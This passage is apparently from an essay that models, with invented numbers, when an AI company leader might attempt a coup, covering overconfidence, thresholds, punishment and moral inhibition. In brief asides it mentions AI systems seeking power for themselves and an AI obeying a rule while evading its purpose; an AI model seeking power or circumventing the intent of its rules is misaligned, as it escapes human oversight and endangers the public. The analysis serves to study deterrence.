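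Coup researchers use the same condition. According to Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, plotters act if the payoffs of success and failure, weighted by their probabilities, add up to more than the value of the status quo. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, sets the value of the status quo at zero and treats the gain from success as roughly equal to the loss from failure, since both are hard to measure. Zhu therefore suggests that plotters need at least a 50% chance of success.

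About half of all coup attempts succeed. If plotters acted only when they had at least a 50% chance, and judged their chances accurately, well over half of attempts should succeed, because many plotters would have better odds than the minimum. So either many plotters accept lower odds or they overestimate their own.

### When the error changes the decision

An inflated estimate changes what a leader does only if his threshold lies between the probability the evidence supports and the one he believes. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance and he believes 26%, which is how high the highest of the five leaders' guesses was on average in the earlier example. The table shows three leaders who make this mistake but have different thresholds. The expected gain is the probability minus the threshold, on the scale where failure is worth 0 and success 1.

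| Threshold | Gain the leader expects | Gain the evidence implies | His decision | His decision with accurate odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.64 | −0.80 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.20 | +0.06 | −0.10 | Attempts | Refuses |
| 0.01 | +0.25 | +0.09 | Attempts | Attempts |

Only the leader with a threshold of 0.20 acts differently because of his mistake. He calculates a small expected gain, but the evidence implies a larger expected loss.

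A founder's overconfidence hurts him most when his estimated odds barely exceed his threshold for going ahead. With a threshold of 0.25, he expects a gain of 0.01, but the evidence implies a loss of 0.15. With a threshold of 0.11, the implied loss is only 0.01.

### Why thresholds differ

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), describes what such a threshold depends on. He mainly discusses AI systems that might seize power for themselves, but one of his examples is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a new identity.

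Suppose a woman considering a theft values prison at 0, her present life at 60, and life on the run with the money at 70. She would need at least a 86% chance of success (60 ÷ 70) to justify the attempt, so an even chance is far too low. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 30, the threshold would fall to 43%, and the theft would look worthwhile at even odds.

An AI company leader's threshold depends on how much he values having more than he already does. Suppose he has $10 billion, would control $10 trillion if he succeeded, and would keep $10,000 if he failed. If each dollar is worth the same to him, his threshold is about 0.1%. If he cares equally about each tenfold increase, failure would take him down six steps and success would take him up only three, so his threshold is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. His decision would be the same in either case whether he put his chance at 10% or 26%.

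The main attraction would probably be power rather than money. Forethought suggests that a successful coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give the plotters control over the rest of the world. If not attempting is worth 20 and failure 0, an attempt is worth making when its chance of success exceeds 20% for a prize worth 100, 2% for a prize worth 1,000, and 0.2% for a prize worth 10,000. For someone who sets no limit on the value of ruling the world, this threshold approaches zero. Even the lowest chance that the record supports, about 1%, would then be enough for him to try, and his overconfidence would make no difference to the decision.

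A threshold can also be low because the leader has little to lose. Zhu cites Idi Amin, who in 1971 overthrew Uganda's president, who was trying to remove him from his military command. A company head who was about to lose his company, or who expected a rival to seize power first, might also see little value in doing nothing. If that value fell from 20 to 5, with success still worth 100, his threshold would fall from 20% to 5%.

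His own preparations could have the same effect. Suppose he has already broken the law and thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will find out even if he stops. Stopping is now worth 10 instead of 20, so his threshold has fallen from 20% to 10%. If he believed his chance of success was 15%, he would have refused at the start but would go ahead now.

Something similar happens in corporate fraud. *A Good Man Always Knows His Limitations* (Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues, 2011) describes research by Schrand and Zechman on managers whose companies miss their earnings targets. An overconfident manager is more likely to expect later profits to make up the shortfall. If they don't, he has a larger gap to hide, and fraud may become the only way to keep hiding it, even though he might never have chosen a large fraud at the outset.

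### Misjudging the prize or the penalty

A leader with accurate odds can still make a mistake by overvaluing success. Suppose ruling a country would be worth 100 to him, but he expects it to be worth 250. With *S* at 20 and *F* at 0, his threshold drops from 20% to 8%, so he makes the attempt when he correctly estimates a 10% chance of success.

The evidence on whether business leaders overvalue success is mixed. Loughran and colleagues cite studies in which overconfident executives overpaid for other companies. But the business applicants who became employers tended to underestimate how many people they would hire.

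A leader can easily overvalue a prize by picturing it undamaged. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it in order to rule it. If fighting would ruin enough of what the leader wants, no odds of success would justify it. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government and rebels dividing resources. In that model, a side never fights if its peaceful share is worth more than everything it could win by fighting. In the formula, *S* is then larger than *V*, and the threshold is above 100%.

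Accomplices have even more reason to doubt what success would bring them. Forethought points out that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. If an accomplice values her current position at 20, success at 60 and failure at 0, joining is worthwhile in expectation only if the chance of success is above 33%. If the ruler would soon discard her, so that success is worth only 30, the chance must be above 67%.

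Understating how bad failure would be also makes an attempt seem worthwhile at lower odds of success. South Korea's former president Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026 after his six hours of martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that in December an appeal court reduced a separate 30-year sentence, for sending drones to Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, to 23 years. His former defence minister also got 23 years in that case. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the death penalty for the insurrection and that the appeal ruling is due in January 2027.

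The punishment for failure varies. Zhu finds that leaders who fail to extend their own rule generally suffer less than people who fail to overthrow someone else. Gassebner and colleagues expect the harshest punishments under repressive governments. A company head might therefore hope for leniency from a democracy, but he would have no public office to protect him, and even the presidency didn't protect Yoon for long.

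Two errors can together change a decision that neither would change alone. Suppose not making the attempt (*S*) is worth 40, success (*V*) is worth 100 and failure (*F*) is worth 0. The attempt is then worth making only if the chance of success is above 40%. A leader whose true chance is 10% but who believes it is 26% still refuses. If he also overestimates the value of success at 160, his threshold falls to 25% and he goes ahead. Had he known his chance was 10%, he would have refused even at the lower threshold.

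### Optimism about winning lawfully

A leader's prospects without an attempt are uncertain too, and he may overestimate those as well. Suppose lawful success, such as running the most valuable company in the world, is worth 0.4 to him on the scale where a failed attempt is worth 0 and a successful one 1. Lawful failure is worth 0.1. If his chance of lawful success is one third, not attempting is worth

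(1/3 × 0.4) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.20

But if he believes that chance is 0.6, the result is

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.28

His threshold rises from 20% to 28%, above the 26% chance of success he gives an attempt, so he drops the idea. He inflates the odds of lawful success and of the attempt by about the same factor, roughly three, and in this example that general optimism keeps him within the law.

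The business owners Cooper and colleagues surveyed were optimistic in this way. If AI leaders resemble them, at least part of their overconfidence counts against an attempt. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay argues that even an AI system with selfish aims might do better by selling its services and accumulating wealth lawfully, because everyone else would resist a takeover.

The two errors usually don't cancel, though. In this example, general optimism raises the leader's estimate of an attempt's odds by 16 points but his threshold by only 8. If his threshold with accurate beliefs lies between 18% and 26%, the errors cancel and he correctly refuses. If it lies between 10% and 18%, he still makes an attempt that accurate odds wouldn't justify. Optimism also raises the threshold less when lawful success and lawful failure are closer in value. If they were worth 0.3 and 0.15, his threshold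 would rise only from 20% to 24%, and he would make the attempt.

Selective pessimism is more dangerous. A leader who overrates an attempt but is certain his company will lose to its rivals would value his lawful prospects at only 0.1, so his threshold would be 10%. Musk's contrasting forecasts about Mars and OpenAI suggest that one person can combine such optimism and pessimism.

### Being too sure to check

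Overprecision affects whether the leader looks for more evidence before acting, but it doesn't change the formula if his best estimate stays the same.

Suppose a leader values success at 100, not attempting at 20 and failure at 0, and his best estimate of the chance of success is 26%. He knows he could be wrong, and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 6% or 46%. If he acts now, the expected value is 26. If a test could first show him which figure is right, he would attempt at 46% and keep his 20 otherwise, for an average of 33. The test adds 7 to the expected value, so he should run it unless its drawbacks, such as a higher risk of discovery, would subtract more than that.

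Another leader also estimates 26% but is sure that the true figure is either 22% or 30%. Both are above his 20% threshold, so no result he expects would change his mind, and he sees no reason to run the test. If the evidence would have pointed to 10%, he never finds out. The small-business owners who could have earned more by looking up their sales seem to have reasoned this way.

Being too certain of an estimate can also protect the public when the estimate is low. A leader who puts his chance of seizing power at 14%, and is sure it lies between 12% and 16%, has no reason to look for evidence that his chance is higher.

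### What punishment can do

Punishment lowers *F*, the value of failure. With *V* at 100 and *S* at 20, reducing *F* from 0 to −20 raises the threshold from 20% to 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. A leader who believes his chance is 26% would have gone ahead before but now refuses, so the punishment protects the public without correcting his estimate.

Extra punishment deters a more confident leader less, because he gives less weight to what happens if he fails. It lowers an attempt's expected value by 18 for someone who believes his chance of success is 10%, by about 15 for someone who believes it is 26%, and by only 2 for someone who believes it is 90%.

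It also shrinks as the prize grows. The last column of the table shows how low *F* would have to be to deter a leader who believes his chance is 26%.

| Value of success | Threshold if failure is worth 0 | Threshold if failure is worth −20 | Value of failure needed to stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 33% | −8 |
| 200 | 10% | 18% | −43 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4% | −324 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | −3,486 |

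When success is worth 1,000, the same punishment still nearly doubles the threshold, but only from 2% to 4%. To stop the leader, the negative value of failure would have to be about 16 times the positive value of his present life. A state may have no worse threat than life imprisonment or execution. Making success nearly impossible could still deter him, but only if he believed success was that unlikely.

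*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026) has a similar limit in its mathematical model of soldiers who can refuse an order to attack. The soldiers refuse when they think their chance of capture is greater than the reward for attacking divided by the penalty for capture. If the reward is a tenth of the penalty, any chance of capture above 10% deters them. If it is half the penalty, the chance must exceed 50%, and if the two are equal, even certain capture won't deter them.

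Deterrence also depends on what the person being threatened believes. Ellsberg (1968) stressed in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it, so that person must find a way to make it plausible. A severe law would do little to deter a leader who was sure that no court would apply it to him.

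Loughran and colleagues looked for this pattern among 1,354 young people convicted of serious offences in Arizona and Pennsylvania. Every six months, they compared each person's estimate of their own risk of being caught with their estimate of someone else's. For a given estimate of other people's risk, a 10% increase in this gap was associated with a 2.2% higher likelihood of offending, or 1.4% for crimes that bring in money.

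That association is modest, and it may run partly the other way, since someone who has just got away with a crime has reason to think he is hard to catch. Some may have been right. Teenagers who steal cars are also very different from chief executives, but the result fits the idea that people who see themselves as exceptions are harder to deter.

### The leader's gain and everyone else's loss

So far *V*, *S* and *F* have been the leader's own values, and a decision that is right by those values can be terrible for everyone else. Studies that Gassebner and colleagues cite link coups to lower growth and investment. They attribute the damage to growth mainly to successful coups against democracies, and find that successful coups also worsen democratic institutions and increase violence. Forethought fears that a ruler who no longer needed human supporters could commit atrocities.

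Suppose the outcome is worth 0 to society if nobody tries, −10 if an attempt fails and −1,000 if it succeeds. An attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of −109, and one with a 50% chance has an expected value of −505. Society has no action threshold in this example because any attempt is worse for it than no attempt, and a higher chance of success lowers the expected value further.

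Overconfidence therefore harms society by adding attempts, but those extra attempts are less likely to succeed than the ones made by leaders who judged their odds accurately. A leader who learned that his chance was 10% instead of 26% might give up or wait until it really was 50%. Waiting would give other people time to strengthen their defences, and many who waited would never act, but an accurate estimate deters a leader only while his odds are poor.

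Some leaders might sincerely believe that their rule would benefit society. Zhu notes that plotters often claim to act in the national interest and that a few have had some justification, such as the officers who removed Niger's president in 2010 after he dissolved a court that opposed him. A leader who thinks his rule would save the world counts the benefit to the whole world in *V*, so his threshold may be close to zero. Correcting his estimate of the odds would do little to deter him, because his main error is about what would happen if he won.

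Punishment may also do little to deter such a person. LSE's *Daniel Ellsberg* recounts that Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers knowing it would end his career and assuming he would spend the rest of his life in prison. He did it to inform the public, but someone with a worse cause, such as seizing power, could be just as willing to accept those consequences.

Forethought argues that powerful people have a selfish reason to support protections against coups if they reason from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who would end up in charge. Suppose ten people are equally likely to be the one who seizes power. The winner gets 100 and the others get 0, so the gamble is worth 10 to each of them, but each would get 20 if nobody tries. All ten should want strong protections. But a leader who overplaces himself and thinks he has a 25% chance of winning values the gamble at 25, so he may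 oppose the protections.

### Conscience and vague odds

Most people would not try to take over a country even if they expected to gain from it. Carlsmith calls this reluctance *inhibition*, and it is not yet in the formula. Suppose the leader's moral objections to breaking the law and betraying others subtract 10 from the value of an attempt, whether he succeeds or fails. The expected value before that subtraction must then be at least 30, instead of 20, for him to try. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, the chance of success he needs rises from 20% to 30%, so he would not try if he believed his chance was 26%.

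A moral cost of fixed size, like a fixed punishment, matters less as the prize grows. If the prize is worth 1,000, the threshold chance of success is only 3%. But the formula doesn't apply to someone who regards the act as forbidden, because they don't weigh the wrong against the prize. Carlsmith warns that an AI system might obey a rule against lying or killing while finding a way around its purpose. People can do this too. A leader might persuade himself that he was only taking temporary control in an emergency.

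Another objection is that maximizing expected value can justify strange choices when a prize is vast and the chance of winning it is tiny. If a leader's present life is worth 20, failure 0 and success a billion, he should make an attempt even at odds of one in 40 million. Most people would distrust any argument with that conclusion. They could reject it by limiting how much any outcome can be worth. If the limit were 2,000, the leader would need at least a 1% chance of success to justify an attempt. But the record supports a chance between about 1% and about 20%, so a leader who valued the prize enormously could justify an attempt without relying on such extreme odds.

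Vague odds may deter people more than low odds do. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) observed that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply when the probabilities are highly ambiguous. Suppose a leader's best estimate of his chance of success is 26%, but he thinks it could be as low as 5%. If he acts on the midpoint, 15.5%, and requires at least a 20% chance, he would refuse to make the attempt, and his caution would offset his overestimate.

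Overprecision would remove much of that protection. If he were sure the chance was at least 22%, the midpoint would be 24%, and he would go ahead.

### Changing the numbers

All these values are invented. Nobody has measured what ruling a country would be worth to the head of an AI company, and he might not know either. Changing the numbers shows which results depend on them.

The next table varies the supported probability but keeps the error the same size, multiplying the odds by about three. It assumes failure is worth 0. The last column gives the value success must have, as a multiple of the value of the leader's present position, for the error to change his decision.

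| Supported probability | Subjective probability | Success relative to his present position |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 32 to 100 times |
| 10% | 26% | 4 to 10 times |
| 20% | 44% | 2.3 to 5 times |

The true odds therefore determine which leaders overconfidence can mislead. If the chance is really 1%, overconfidence misleads only very ambitious leaders, because the others would refuse even at 3%. If the chance is 20%, a leader who values success at three times what he has now could mistakenly make an attempt. Across the range of chances the evidence supports, an error of this size could change the decision of a leader with any threshold between about 1% and 44%. A smaller error affects fewer leaders. Believing the chance is 15% when the evidence supports 10% changes a leader's decision only if he values success at about 7 to 10 times his present position.

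Some results depend heavily on the numbers. The punishment that deters a leader who puts his chance of success at 26% would not deter one who puts it at 40%, and optimism about lawful success may or may not be enough to prevent an attempt. The direction of each effect is more reliable. A worse failure or a better lawful prospect always raises the chance of success a leader needs before an attempt is worthwhile to him, though by less as the prize grows. If both success and failure would leave society worse off, it prefers no attempt whatever the odds.

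The formula can't show how many leaders have thresholds in the range where overconfidence matters. Most leaders may have thresholds far above that range, because they are content with what they have or think seizing power is wrong. But outsiders can't observe a leader's threshold, and a leader with a low one has a strong reason to hide it.
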